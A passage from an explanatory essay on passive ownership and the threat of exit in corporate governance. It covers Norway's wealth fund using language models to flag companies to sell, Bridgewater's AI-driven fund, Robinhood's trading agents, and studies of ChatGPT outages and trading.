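To estimate χ, the researchers used the fact that the same investor faces different rivals in different shares. They compared how strongly the investor reacted to the price of each share, depending on who else was trading it, and found that χ was about 3. If all active investors are alike and make up a fraction a of the market, then M = a × E, which gives

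M = aE₀ ÷ (1 + χa)

This implies that a 1% fall in the active share of the market, a, lowers the market's elasticity, M, by about 1 ÷ (1 + χa) percent. With χ = 3 and two-thirds of the market active, elasticity falls by a third of a percent, so other investors make up for about two-thirds of the loss. Active investing fell by 32% over twenty years, which would lower elasticity by about 11%, the fall that Haddad and colleagues report.

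The model assumes that only existing investors adjust, but new ones might arrive. The researchers therefore also compared changes in passive ownership with changes in elasticity for individual shares, including changes caused by additions to an index, and again found that about a third of the effect remained. The idea that a few active traders are enough is therefore mostly right, but the remaining third is substantial. Active investors' own tendency to react to prices also matters, and it rose until 2007 and has fallen since.

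An 11% drop in elasticity means that a sale of a given size moves the price about 12% more. An informed owner's exit, which lowered the price by $6 in the earlier example, would now lower it by about $6.70. This larger fall might not strengthen the threat of exit, because sales that have nothing to do with the company would also move the price more, and managers would lose money more often through no fault of their own. The owner would also get less for a large block, and studies of liquidity suggest that the threat weakens when shares are harder to sell.

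*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2025) examines how much share prices reflect companies' earnings before they are announced. If investors have already found out that profits are poor, much of the price fall comes before the announcement. The paper estimates that thirty years of growth in passive ownership reduced the information in prices before announcements by about a quarter of its average. Suppose bad results lower a share price by $10 in total, and $6 of that fall used to come before the announcement. After a reduction of a quarter, $4.50 would come before the announcement and $5.50 on the day.

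The chief executive loses the same $10 either way, but the less investors find out for themselves, the more the price depends on the earnings announcement, which encourages the short-termism that Edmans described. The size of the effect is open to interpretation, because it equals only a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in the data.

*The Value of Information* (2026), however, cites studies which found that price informativeness has risen since the 1960s, especially for large, growing companies. Both this and Sammon's finding can be true, because cheaper computing and better data could have raised informativeness by more than passive investing lowered it. So prices can still be good guides to companies' prospects even though over a third of the market's owners take no part in setting them.

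### Who makes the decisions

Nobody at an index fund decides to sell a company's shares because of its managers, but people make the rules the fund follows. Nasdaq staff chose the multiple of three and the threshold of 40 companies, and they had a commercial interest in the outcome because Nasdaq competes with other exchanges for listings. S&P's committee, which can overrule the investors it consults, chose to keep the profit requirement. That requirement is the closest any of these rules comes to exit, since it means declining to buy a company because of its results. However, profit is an imperfect measure of management, since a well-run company can lose money while it builds a factory and a badly run one can be profitable for years.

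Savers choose a fund's mandate when they choose the fund. A saver who distrusts Musk can move from a Nasdaq-100 fund to an S&P 500 fund, but has to sell shares in about a hundred other companies to do so. People at the fund companies still decide how to vote the shares, so index funds can influence a company even though they have given up the choice to sell its shares. A large enough owner can mostly follow an index and still sell its shares in particular companies, as Norway's wealth fund does.

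## Norway's wealth fund and the language models that flag companies to sell

Norway invests its oil and gas revenues in the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). It is worth about $2.2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of all listed shares worldwide, spread across around 7,200 companies, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.

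The finance ministry asks the fund to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk and gives it a benchmark index, the FTSE Global All Cap. Norges Bank Investment Management, a division of the central bank, invests the money. The fund holds most of the companies in the index and can leave others out as long as it stays within a limit on tracking error, a measure of how far its returns stray from the index's. This lets staff sell a company's shares, or decline to buy them, because they expect its conduct to cost its owners money. The fund calls these decisions risk-based divestments. It made 58 of them in 2025 and has made 633 since 2012, according to the division's report *Responsible investment 2025*.

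### How the fund finds companies to sell

Four times a year, the index provider announces which companies will join the index, and staff assess the risks in the new companies' business models. Staff also check every company in the index and the portfolio each quarter, follow the news daily for incidents and controversies, and review markets and industries where a particular risk is high.

| Check | Companies analysed in 2025 | Decisions to sell or not to buy | Share |
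|---|---|---|---|
| Companies joining the index | 423 | 17 | 4.0% |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Daily monitoring | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |
| Thematic reviews | 281 | 22 | 7.8% |

An ordinary index fund would have had to buy all 423 companies newly added to the index. The quarterly check led to only one sale, probably because few companies change much in three months, whereas daily monitoring picks up things that have just gone wrong. Staff can also raise concerns with a company instead of selling its shares, and the monitoring led them to start or continue talks with 73 companies.

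In 2024 a small producer of agricultural commodities joined the index. Staff found signs of false accounts and corrupt practices, including tax evasion and money laundering, as well as heavy debts and unpaid suppliers, so the fund didn't buy the shares. The shares then did worse than the market, and in 2025 the decision gained the fund 52 million kroner, or about $5 million. This is the kind of exit Hirschman's theory requires, because people looked at how managers were running the company and refused to own it.

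Many of the 58 decisions were less clearly about managers. The fund put 32 in categories for companies exposed to markets where some kind of harm is common, including 19 for human rights. It put only six in categories for poor risk management, five for consumers and one for water. Five more concerned high greenhouse gas emissions, and the remaining 15 concerned other risks. A company in the first group may well be badly run, but its category describes only where it does business.

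### What the language models do

The team that monitors these risks began using Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, in its daily work in November 2024, according to a fund spokesperson quoted in TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches*. In 2025 the fund began using language models to screen every company on its first day in the equity portfolio.

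The screening starts when the fund first buys shares in a company. A model searches public information about the company, including sources that commercial data vendors don't usually cover. If it finds signs of a problem such as forced labour, corruption or fraud, it searches further and writes a summary. Staff receive the assessment within 24 hours of the purchase, judge whether the problem could cost the fund money, and decide what to do. Because the fund already owns the shares by then, it has to sell them if it wants to avoid the company.

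The fund finds the models most useful for smaller companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may appear only in a local newspaper in the local language. Using the models there could strengthen the threat of exit, which failed in the earlier example once q, the chance that an owner would notice misbehaviour, fell below two-thirds. The chief executive of a small company that no foreign analyst follows might reasonably have thought q was close to zero, but software that reads the local press about thousands of companies raises it.

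However, the price still has to fall when the fund sells. The fund's average stake of about 1.5% is far below the 5% that usually makes an investor a blockholder. Other traders learn more from a sale if they know the reason for it, but the fund's report doesn't name the commodity producer.

The fund says "in multiple instances" it sold shares that the models had flagged before the wider market reacted, and so avoided potential losses. It gives no number, names or dates. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how every flagged share that the fund sold performed afterwards, including any that went up. The 58 decisions don't help either, because the fund doesn't show how many began with a language model.

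The published returns cannot settle the matter either, because they cover all divestments since 2012, most of which came before the fund used these models. Divestments lowered the return on the fund's shares by 0.04 percentage points in 2025. Since 2012 they have raised the cumulative return by 0.68 percentage points, which is only about 0.01 points a year because the gains compound. The total gain is 12 billion kroner ($1.3 billion), less than 0.1% of the fund, and more than half of it came from climate-related divestments.

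One bad year is little evidence against these decisions, because the fund expects some of them to take a long time to pay off. In 2018 it sold its shares in a steel producer with a poor safety record and large environmental liabilities. The shares matched or slightly beat the market for several years before falling behind. By 2025 the sale had gained the fund 115 million kroner, but the fund chose this example itself, so it may not be typical.

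### What human review can and can't catch

The fund says its staff always review the models' information before making a decision. At a seminar in March 2026, officials said the fund did not yet let AI make investment decisions because the tools still made errors (Reuters, *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*, 2026). In terms of the four layers, the fund has delegated much of the search for information and some of the execution, since AI also helps it choose when to trade, but its staff still decide what to sell.

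But staff can review only the companies the model flags. Suppose 1,000 companies enter the portfolio and 50 of them have serious problems. The model flags 60 companies, including 40 of those 50. Staff investigate all 60, clear 20 and sell the other 40. They have prevented every mistaken sale, but the ten bad companies the model missed stay in the portfolio unreviewed.

The fund's account of its monitoring gives no error rate for its own models, no estimate of missed cases and no indication of how long staff spend on each company. The four checks in the table covered about 1,600 companies, or roughly six each working day, but an outsider can't tell whether staff spent an hour or a week on each one without knowing how many people did the work. The fund could estimate how many cases the models miss by having staff investigate a random sample of the companies the models didn't flag, but its account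 mentions no such test.

The fund's other checks and outsiders may catch some of what the models miss. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies after media reports about its investments in companies linked to Israel's military, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway's Oil Fund Sells Holdings in 11 Israeli Companies Amid Gaza Outcry* (2025). The episode shows that journalists can make the fund address an issue, but it isn't evidence for or against the language models.

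Some problems at companies are never reported publicly. The Council on Ethics, an independent body that the finance ministry appoints, has spent two decades investigating companies in the fund. In *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the council notes that the media often miss abuses of workers because poor conditions are common and socially accepted. It has therefore sent consultants to factories and plantations. At some Indian companies, interviews and documents showed that 90% of the workers were migrants from elsewhere in the country and that almost none of them had a formal contract, according to the council's *Work under the various criteria*. The council has also found that companies with good written policies don't always follow them, so a model that searches public documents may find only the policy.

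The council also warns that AI makes information easier to gather but may also make it easier to manipulate. For instance, a company that expects software to screen it could fill the web with favourable articles, or a rival could plant accusations.

According to a committee report from Stortinget, Norway's parliament, the central bank's own supervisors looked at its use of AI in general and found that it had set rules for responsible use and was still developing its controls. They also noted that the technology brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty.

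Under its 2026–2028 strategy, the fund aims to halve manual processes and create "digital colleagues" for routine tasks, according to European Pensions' *NBIM 'all-in on AI' as it publishes updated strategy*. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, told Reuters that it would eventually "trust that the agent can make some of the decisions" while staff monitored what it did. The unpublished error rates would then matter more, because staff would no longer make those decisions themselves.

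### Exclusions on ethical grounds

Risk-based divestments are meant to make money. Until November 2025 the fund also had a separate procedure for excluding companies that Norway did not want to own, whatever the effect on returns. It excluded companies for products such as tobacco, nuclear weapons and coal, and for conduct such as serious human rights violations, environmental damage or corruption. The finance ministry wrote the criteria, the Council on Ethics investigated and made recommendations, and the central bank's board decided. The council and the bank published their reasons.

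From 2015 to 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's recommendation. It handled coal cases itself, and at the end of 2025 the list included 65 companies excluded because of coal.

Since 2006, exclusions have reduced the cumulative return on the fund's share index by 2.42 percentage points, or about 0.03 points a year. Product exclusions, mainly of weapons manufacturers, reduced it by 3.51 points, while conduct exclusions, which are the closest to a judgment on a company's managers, raised it by 1.10.

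The procedure was much slower than a 24-hour screening. The council assessed more than 1,000 cases over the period and contacted about 60 companies a year. Each company could give its side early on, and any company facing exclusion for its conduct could comment on a draft recommendation. This gave managers time to change course before the fund sold. Some companies improved conditions at their factories after the council investigated and talked to them. Both the talks and the threat of a sale influenced these companies, so their cases can't show whether selling for moral reasons changes companies.

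On 4 November 2025 parliament asked the government to review the fund's ethical rules, and the government appointed a committee three days later, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The pensions magazine IPE reported that one reason for the review was that the rules might have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings.

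Under the temporary guidelines that took effect on 7 November, the bank can lift old exclusions but can't decide on new ones. The council still investigates companies, but it now sends its assessments to the bank without publishing them. The bank can respond by talking to the company, voting, or selling the shares as an ordinary investment decision. If it sells, other investors may no longer learn what the council found, so they learn less about the company from the sale than they did from a published exclusion.

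The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026. It wants the bank to generally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The council would still assess companies independently but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The bank would decide whether to influence a company or sell its shares, and the public would still learn which companies it excluded and why. The proposals would also let the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers based in countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

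The nuclear weapons proposal drew furious criticism the same day, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Others objected to the shift in power. Amnesty International warns in *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* that the changes could greatly weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and reduce transparency. The committee would also let financial considerations override ethical ones in some cases, according to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026; roughly, "Does not want to tighten the oil fund's climate requirements").

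These criticisms have some merit, because the bank's main task is to earn a return, and the proposals would give it the choice that the council's public recommendations used to constrain. But a company that expects the bank to talk to it before selling has a chance to improve while the fund is still an owner. The Norwegian government plans to consult the public and then put its own proposal to parliament. The temporary guidelines will apply until a new framework takes effect.

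## Bridgewater's machine-learning fund and Robinhood's trading agents

Norway's wealth fund uses language models to find companies whose shares it might want to sell, but its staff make the decision. Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund firm, runs a fund that bases its decisions mainly on AI. Robinhood, an American brokerage app for private investors, lets AI agents trade in customers' accounts, and customers can choose not to approve each trade. A model can decide what to sell in both Bridgewater's fund and Robinhood's accounts, but so far neither puts much pressure on any particular company's managers.

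### How Bridgewater's fund works

Bridgewater runs hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people that can bet on prices falling as well as rising. Its AI fund began trading on 1 July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, as Basak reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (2024). The firm had been testing the strategy since late 2023 with about $100 million from its main fund, Pure Alpha. It had spent more than a decade building the technology and planned to add models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and others.

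Bridgewater calls the system its artificial investment associate, or AIA. According to Bridgewater's *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*, AIA generates the "investment logic" that the fund follows. AI tools also analyse economic evidence, which may include texts, and help divide the fund's money among assets. The firm warns that the tools' output will inevitably contain errors, possibly serious ones, and that it may discover some of them only after it has started using a tool.

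In one test Basak describes, Bridgewater asked how asset prices would change if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods. In another, it asked what would happen to bond prices as the US central bank reduced its bond holdings. A fund can trade on the answers. If the model forecasts that tariffs will raise inflation, for example, the fund might sell bonds, which usually lose value when inflation rises.

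Greg Jensen, who runs the fund, said that language models make things up and don't know "what greed is, what fear is". He said people would help the system manage risk, acquire data and execute trades. This is almost the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which fund managers decide what to trade and programs execute the trades.

It is hard to tell how much control these people have, because neither Jensen's description nor the firm's risk notice gives the limits on the fund's bets or the number of times staff have overruled the system. The model is effectively in charge if they reject one trade in a hundred, but closer to an adviser if they reject one in three.

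Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes the firm's goal as an artificial investor that can match or exceed its human experts in everything they do. The firm admits that a good investor's judgment takes years to develop and is hard to explain to another person or an AI. Owners who want to delegate have the same problem, because they can't write a standard into a mandate if they can't put it into words.

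### The fund's size and returns

HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater* (2026) reports that the strategy had passed $5 billion by March 2026, but gives no source. Bridgewater's SEC filing that month shows $3.3 billion of gross assets, 14 owners and a minimum investment of $10 million, according to Hedge Funds List's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*. Both figures could be right if some clients invest in the strategy through other funds or accounts, but the $3.3 billion is better supported.

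Information on the fund's returns is less complete. In 2025 Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said the fund had performed comparably to the firm's human-led strategies and that its returns were unrelated to theirs, GMT8 Press reported. He didn't disclose the returns. Later figures show a gap, with the AI fund up 6.5% for the year when the firm's headline gain was 26%, according to InvestmentNews' *Bridgewater soars 26% to lead pack of biggest hedge funds*. Pure Alpha finished the year up 33%, and the S&P 500 rose just under 17%, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha outpaces peers with 33% 2025 gain*.

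Bar Dea may have been talking about an earlier period, or about returns relative to risk. By that second measure, a fund that earns 6.5% has done about as well as one that earns 26% with four times the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether the machine or the people invested better without knowing how much risk the AI fund took, and part of one year is too short to judge by anyway.

### Why the fund's sales tell managers little

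Bridgewater calls this a macro strategy, meaning it bets on economies and whole markets. If its model forecasts a recession, the fund might sell $100 million of S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index. The market makers who buy them may protect themselves by selling the shares in the index. In that case, they would sell about $200,000 of shares in a company that makes up 0.2% of the index, regardless of its chief executive's competence or honesty.

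Unlike the pension fund's routine sale in January, this sale may reflect information about the economy. It still doesn't restrain the chief executive, who loses the same amount regardless of how they behave.

### Models that choose between companies

A fund whose model picks individual shares could respond to how managers run a company. Evidence from hedge funds suggests that generative AI, the kind that produces text, helps funds pick shares. Sheng, Sun, Yang and colleagues found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns 2 to 4% a year higher than those that didn't. An abnormal return is a fund's return minus the return expected from the market and the fund's other known risks.

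Funds seldom announce how they use AI, so the researchers inferred AI use from the funds' trades. They used ChatGPT to extract signals about companies from transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, and measured how closely each fund's trades followed those signals. They then compared the returns of AI adopters with those of other funds before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For example, if adopters' annual returns had been 1 percentage point higher than the other funds' before the release and 5 points higher afterwards, the researchers would attribute the 4-point increase to AI.

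The comparison accounts for lasting differences between the two groups, but not for everything that changed at the same time. Funds that took up AI early may also have hired better analysts that year, and the researchers link the gains partly to the funds' AI talent. Higher returns also don't show that a model made the decisions, since an analyst who reads a model's good summary may trade better too. The more useful finding for exit is that the advantage came from information about individual companies, which, unlike an inflation forecast, can include evidence of bad management.

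Human selling is also easier to beat than one might expect. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues (2023) compared each sale by professional fund managers with the sale of a randomly chosen share from the same portfolio. The managers were good at buying, but on average they would have done better if they had chosen which shares to sell at random.

The managers seemed to think harder about what to buy than what to sell. When they sold, they tended to pick shares that had recently done very well or very badly, a quick but poor way to choose. Their sales were better on days when companies announced earnings, perhaps because the new information made them look at the company again.

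These results pose a problem for the theory of exit. If other traders take such a sale as bad news, they lower the price of a company that will probably do better than the fund manager's other holdings. However, fund managers aren't necessarily the large, well-informed owners in Edmans's model, and many of their sales are made to raise cash for the next purchase. A machine-learning model could at least evaluate every holding equally thoroughly every night. Whether its sales would discipline a company's executives depends on whether it uses more than price patterns.

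### How Robinhood's agents trade

Some private investors ask a chatbot for advice but place the orders themselves. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its app to trade for them. An agent can trade only with the money the customer puts in a separate account. The app notifies the customer after each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. The agents could trade only shares at first, but Robinhood later added options and cryptocurrencies.

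On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a version inside the app, so customers don't need an outside agent. They choose a model from one of several AI companies and describe a strategy. They must approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. According to Finder, Robinhood is still introducing the approval setting for outside agents, and not every customer has it yet. The company also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock.

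According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read the details of all of a customer's accounts, including past orders, but can trade only in its own account. This protects the customer's main savings, but it also prevents the agent from selling shares held there. If the agent finds that a company in the main account has been hiding debts, it can only tell the customer. For most of the customer's money, then, the agent can take over only the search for information.

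Robinhood's sample instructions are mostly about prices and portfolios. One is to keep 20% of the account in one company and 80% in another, so the agent would sell shares in whichever had done better. Another is to buy $100 of a share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. If 10,000 customers gave that instruction for the same company, and an informed owner's selling pushed the price down by 2%, their agents would buy $1 million of the shares, which would reduce the fall that was supposed to punish the chief executive.

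Customers could write instructions that come closer to exit, such as telling an agent to sell their shares in any company that changes its auditors twice in three years. A small shareholder has little reason to check the auditors of thirty companies, so the agent could make exit practical for people who now pay no attention to management. Even if the agent found the companies and sold the shares, the customer would still have chosen the standard.

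Most of the data services that Robinhood offers its agents cover options trading, investor sentiment, social media, cryptocurrencies, weather and the trades of members of Congress. One service combines market signals with company fundamentals, and another will provide satellite images of real-world activity. Most cost $5 to $10 a month, and the most expensive costs $30.

### How much money the agents have

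| Date in 2026 | Reported use of Robinhood's trading agents |
|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 accounts |
| 29 September | More than 150,000 customers, and almost 30 million uses of Robinhood's tools a day |
| Late October | More than $250 million in the accounts |
| Late in the year | About 200,000 customers, and more than $1.6 billion of trading since launch |

The July figure comes from The Information, the October one from 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, and the last row from Finder. At the end of September, Robinhood had 28.7 million customers with money in their accounts and held $396 billion for them, according to Pawar's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). About 0.5% of those customers had therefore opened an account for an agent by then, and the agents' accounts held about 0.06% of the money.

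Divided among 200,000 customers, $250 million gives the average agent about $1,250 to invest, compared with almost $14,000 for the average Robinhood customer. A data service at $10 a month would cost $120 a year, nearly a tenth of the agent's money. AI makes reading cheaper, but as in Edmans's theory, a holding this small can't cover the cost of much research into what a chief executive is hiding.

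Thirty million uses of the tools a day is about 200 per customer, but most of these can't be trades. Checking a price or looking up a company also counts as a use. The $1.6 billion in notional volume is a better guide to the amount of trading, though for options this can mean the value of the shares they cover rather than the much smaller amount the customer paid. Even if all of it had been traded in a single month, it would have been less than 0.01% of US share trading.

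The same figure is more than six times what the accounts held in October, which suggests that many agents trade often rather than holding shares for years. Customers were mostly experimenting in July, according to The Information. Some compared an agent's results with their own, some set several agents against each other, and some seemed to use the accounts mainly for research.

If every customer's agent put all its money into one company, the agents would together own a 5% block only if the company was worth $5 billion or less. They would also have to agree on when to sell. Many of them may use the same few models, which would make agreement more likely. Robinhood offers one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which could draw customers to it. If 10,000 agents using that model sold a share after reading the same article, their sales might reflect only one opinion.

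In July it was too early to tell whether the sales made by Robinhood's agents carry information, but the company's income may eventually show this. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms, which pay for them. These firms prefer orders from people without special information, because a firm that buys shares from a well-informed seller is likely to lose money when the price falls. The Information points out that agents reacting to news faster than people might therefore earn Robinhood less per order, while predictable agents might earn it more. If trading firms came to pay much less for agents' orders, this would be good evidence that the agents' sales carry information, as the threat of exit requires.

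### Who is responsible for a trade

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* states that when a customer uses an agent to place orders, "all investment decisions are yours". The customer assumes all the risk and must monitor the account and make sure the agent works as intended. Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents and accepts no responsibility for losses from their decisions. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, says Robinhood is explicit about this division of responsibility.

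In the same disclosures, Robinhood describes the product as a way to automate investment decisions and warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. If an agent relies on an outdated article and sells shares in a sound company overnight, the customer might learn of the decision only from the notification, but under the terms it would still count as the customer's own. Robinhood's support team can compare the instructions with what the agent did and help resolve a dispute, although the terms don't commit Robinhood to refunding the loss.

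Bridgewater's clients are in a different position because the firm chooses to rely on AI. Bridgewater commits to using AI tools for investment decisions only after determining that this is consistent with its obligations to the strategy. A professional firm is therefore responsible for how it oversees the system, even if the system makes a trade that nobody there would have made.

The rules for private investors' agents are still unsettled. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, named AI agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk in its 2026 oversight report, according to Finder. In June a group of House Democrats asked the SEC how it oversees this kind of trading and requested a reply by the end of July.

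### Whether an agent can answer a takeover bid

In a tender offer, each shareholder decides whether to accept the bidder's price. Robinhood emails the details to its customers, who can reply on a special website or ask the support team to reply for them, according to Robinhood's *Mergers, stock splits, and more*. A customer who does nothing keeps the shares. In the accounts that Robinhood manages for customers, its investment team decides whether to accept.

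None of the ten tools that Robinhood listed for agents in June lets an agent accept a tender offer. An agent can use them to look up prices, check holdings, and test, place or cancel an order. An outside agent with access to the customer's email and a web browser might be able to fill in the bidder's form without Robinhood's tools. The agent can more easily sell the shares on the market once a bid has raised the price, and whoever buys them then decides whether to accept the offer.

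The list also has no tool for voting. An agent can sell a company's shares in response to poor management, but it can't use these tools to vote against a director, so the product leaves voting to the customer.

### What each has delegated

| Layer | Bridgewater's AI fund | Robinhood's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | People help with trading | The agent places orders, and Robinhood sends them to trading firms |
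| Information | AI analyses the evidence, and people help acquire data | The agent searches, and the customer can pay for more sources |
| Decision | Mostly the model, though staff manage the risks | The agent, unless the customer has to approve each trade |
| Mandate | Clients choose the fund, and Bridgewater sets its limits | The customer, who may give detailed or vague instructions |

In Robinhood's case, the approval setting matters most. With approval on, the customer can stop a bad sale but still sees only the trades the agent proposes, much as staff at Norway's fund see only the companies the language model flags. A customer who receives several proposals a day may also start approving them without reading them. The records would then show that the customer made each decision, although in practice the agent did.

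A customer who gives a trading agent vague instructions can also hand over part of the mandate. If the customer asks it only to make money, the agent chooses how long to hold shares and whether the conduct of managers matters. The customer could instead set a standard for managers, for example by telling the agent to sell shares in companies that mislead their shareholders. Bridgewater's clients have less freedom to give instructions, but they know they are buying a macro strategy, so they have no reason to expect oversight of individual companies.

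## ChatGPT outages as a test of how far investors rely on AI

Most AI tools leave it to a person to place the order, unlike Bridgewater's machine-learning fund and Robinhood's trading agents. An investor might ask a chatbot about a company and then decide whether to sell. Exchanges record the order but not the conversation, so ordinary trading data can't show how often this happens.

In mid-2023, 11% of private investors in 13 countries used AI tools to help pick or change their investments, according to a survey by the trading platform eToro (*One in ten retail investors using Chat GPT-style AI*, 2023). Two years later, eToro put the share at 19% (*Retail investors flock to AI tools*, 2025), and at 30% in the United States (*US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools*, 2025). *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) found that nearly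 half of the 2,175 private investors surveyed used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since more people will ask a chatbot to explain a set of accounts than to choose a share. None of these surveys shows what the investors would have done without the tool.

### How an outage measures reliance

Technical faults occasionally take ChatGPT offline. Investors then lose the tool, but nothing has changed at the companies whose shares they own. If they trade less than they usually do at that time of day, the difference is a measure of how much they relied on ChatGPT. Economists call this a natural experiment because an accident, rather than a researcher, removes the tool.

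The method counts only the trades that people postpone or give up. It misses investors who consult ChatGPT on Monday night and sell during an outage on Tuesday morning, and those who switch to Claude or Gemini when ChatGPT fails. Investors therefore probably rely on AI more than the method measures.

The method also fails if the stock market causes the outage, for instance because alarming news sends millions of people to ChatGPT at once. But trading would then be heavier during outages, and the studies found that it was lighter.

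### Professional investors and company news

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports a fall of roughly 6%. Both articles come from the researchers' university and describe the same eight outages, so 6 to 10% is a reasonable range. For comparison, Chong cites earlier research on power cuts that affected 0.5% of American electricity customers, in which share turnover fell by 3 to 7% on the first full day.

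Trading volume fell markedly about 30 minutes after ChatGPT went down. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to read and think rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. A financial statement can run to more than a hundred pages, and an investor who can't get a summary may need hours to read it.

The effect was stronger in companies with more shares held by "transient" institutions, which trade often and hold shares for short periods. This is indirect evidence about professional investors, because the data identify who owned the shares but not who was using ChatGPT. It is consistent, though, with the work of Sheng and colleagues, who used ChatGPT outages as a further check on their finding that hedge funds using AI earned higher returns.

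### Private investors

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), Xiaoxue He studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, looking only at private investors. Wholesalers usually fill these investors' orders at prices a fraction of a cent better than the market's, which makes many of the trades recognisable in the data. The final sample covered 2,340 companies whose shares private investors trade actively.

The study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 and was still down when the market closed at 16:00. The study compares those 40 intervals with the same 40 on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March. It leaves out 15 March because ChatGPT also failed that day.

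Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages, and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. The result held after the researcher excluded days with company news and days with major economic announcements. The researcher found no significant effect when treating each outage as if it had happened a day earlier.

If private investors do about 21% of US trading, a 5.6% fall in their volume lowers the total by about 1.2%. Most of the 6 to 10% drop that Cheng and colleagues found must therefore have come from professional investors, and from market makers, who trade less when their customers do. This is only a rough check because the two studies cover different outages, but it supports the view that professionals relied on ChatGPT at least as heavily as private investors did.

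### Whether ChatGPT made the trading better informed

During outages, each trade moved the price less. Both studies found this, but they interpret it in opposite ways.

If investors who have digested the news stop trading, market makers have less reason to suspect that a seller knows something they don't, and each order moves prices less. Cheng and colleagues therefore took the smaller price impact and smaller price swings as signs that informed trading had dropped. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), also reported a narrower gap between market makers' buying and selling prices. In the later study, price impact fell by 15% and the gap that traders actually paid fell by 4.4%. Xiaoxue He treats both declines as improvements and concludes that ChatGPT normally makes shares more expensive to trade by pushing private investors in the same direction.

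One way to tell these explanations apart is to see what the price does next. If sellers know something, the price should stay down, whereas if they have overreacted, it should recover. The later study measures the balance of private investors' trades in each interval:

order imbalance = (purchases − sales) ÷ (purchases + sales)

With 30 purchases and 70 sales, the imbalance is −0.4. When ChatGPT was working, heavy net selling tended to precede lower prices over the next 15 minutes and higher prices three to five days later, which looks like overreaction. The pattern weakened during outages. Most of the differences between outages and normal days are not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the three-day difference became much clearer after the study excluded selling that followed from earlier orders and price moves. Prices showed no such reversal after heavy net buying.

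Cheng and colleagues measured how much each company's investors relied on AI by how far its trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. They found that heavier reliance made prices more informative in the long run. Companies whose investors use a lot of AI may differ from others in ways this measure does not capture, but the result is still the more relevant one for exit, because managers have most to fear from a price that reflects lasting problems.

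Both results can be true if professionals use ChatGPT to absorb a report sooner while many private investors use it to react to a headline. A hedge fund's sale could then bring one company's share price closer to its true value, while in the same week a burst of small sales pushes another company's price too low for three days. The studies differ on which effect is larger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the benefits of trading with ChatGPT may outweigh the risks, whereas the later study describes the collective harm as substantial.

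The case for substantial harm depends heavily on volatility, or how much prices swing. During outages, volatility specific to each company fell by 12.1%, volatility shared by an industry by 20.6%, and volatility shared by the whole market by 27.5%. The last figure is hard to accept as an effect of ChatGPT alone. It would mean that a loss of perhaps 1% of trading by private investors, together with whatever professionals stopped doing, removed more than a quarter of the market's common movement. Each outage also provides only one reading of the whole market, however many companies are in the sample, so one unusual week can strongly affect the result. The outage of 20 March 2023 accounts for about 9% of the total outage time, and it followed the turbulent week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Markets would probably have been calmer on 20 March than in that week even if ChatGPT had kept working.

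Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had a different effect from the shorter outages. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, especially for companies that few analysts and institutions followed. Analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The market loses some trades during a two-hour outage, but during a longer ban it may also lose research that would have helped everyone value the shares.

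### When many investors share one source

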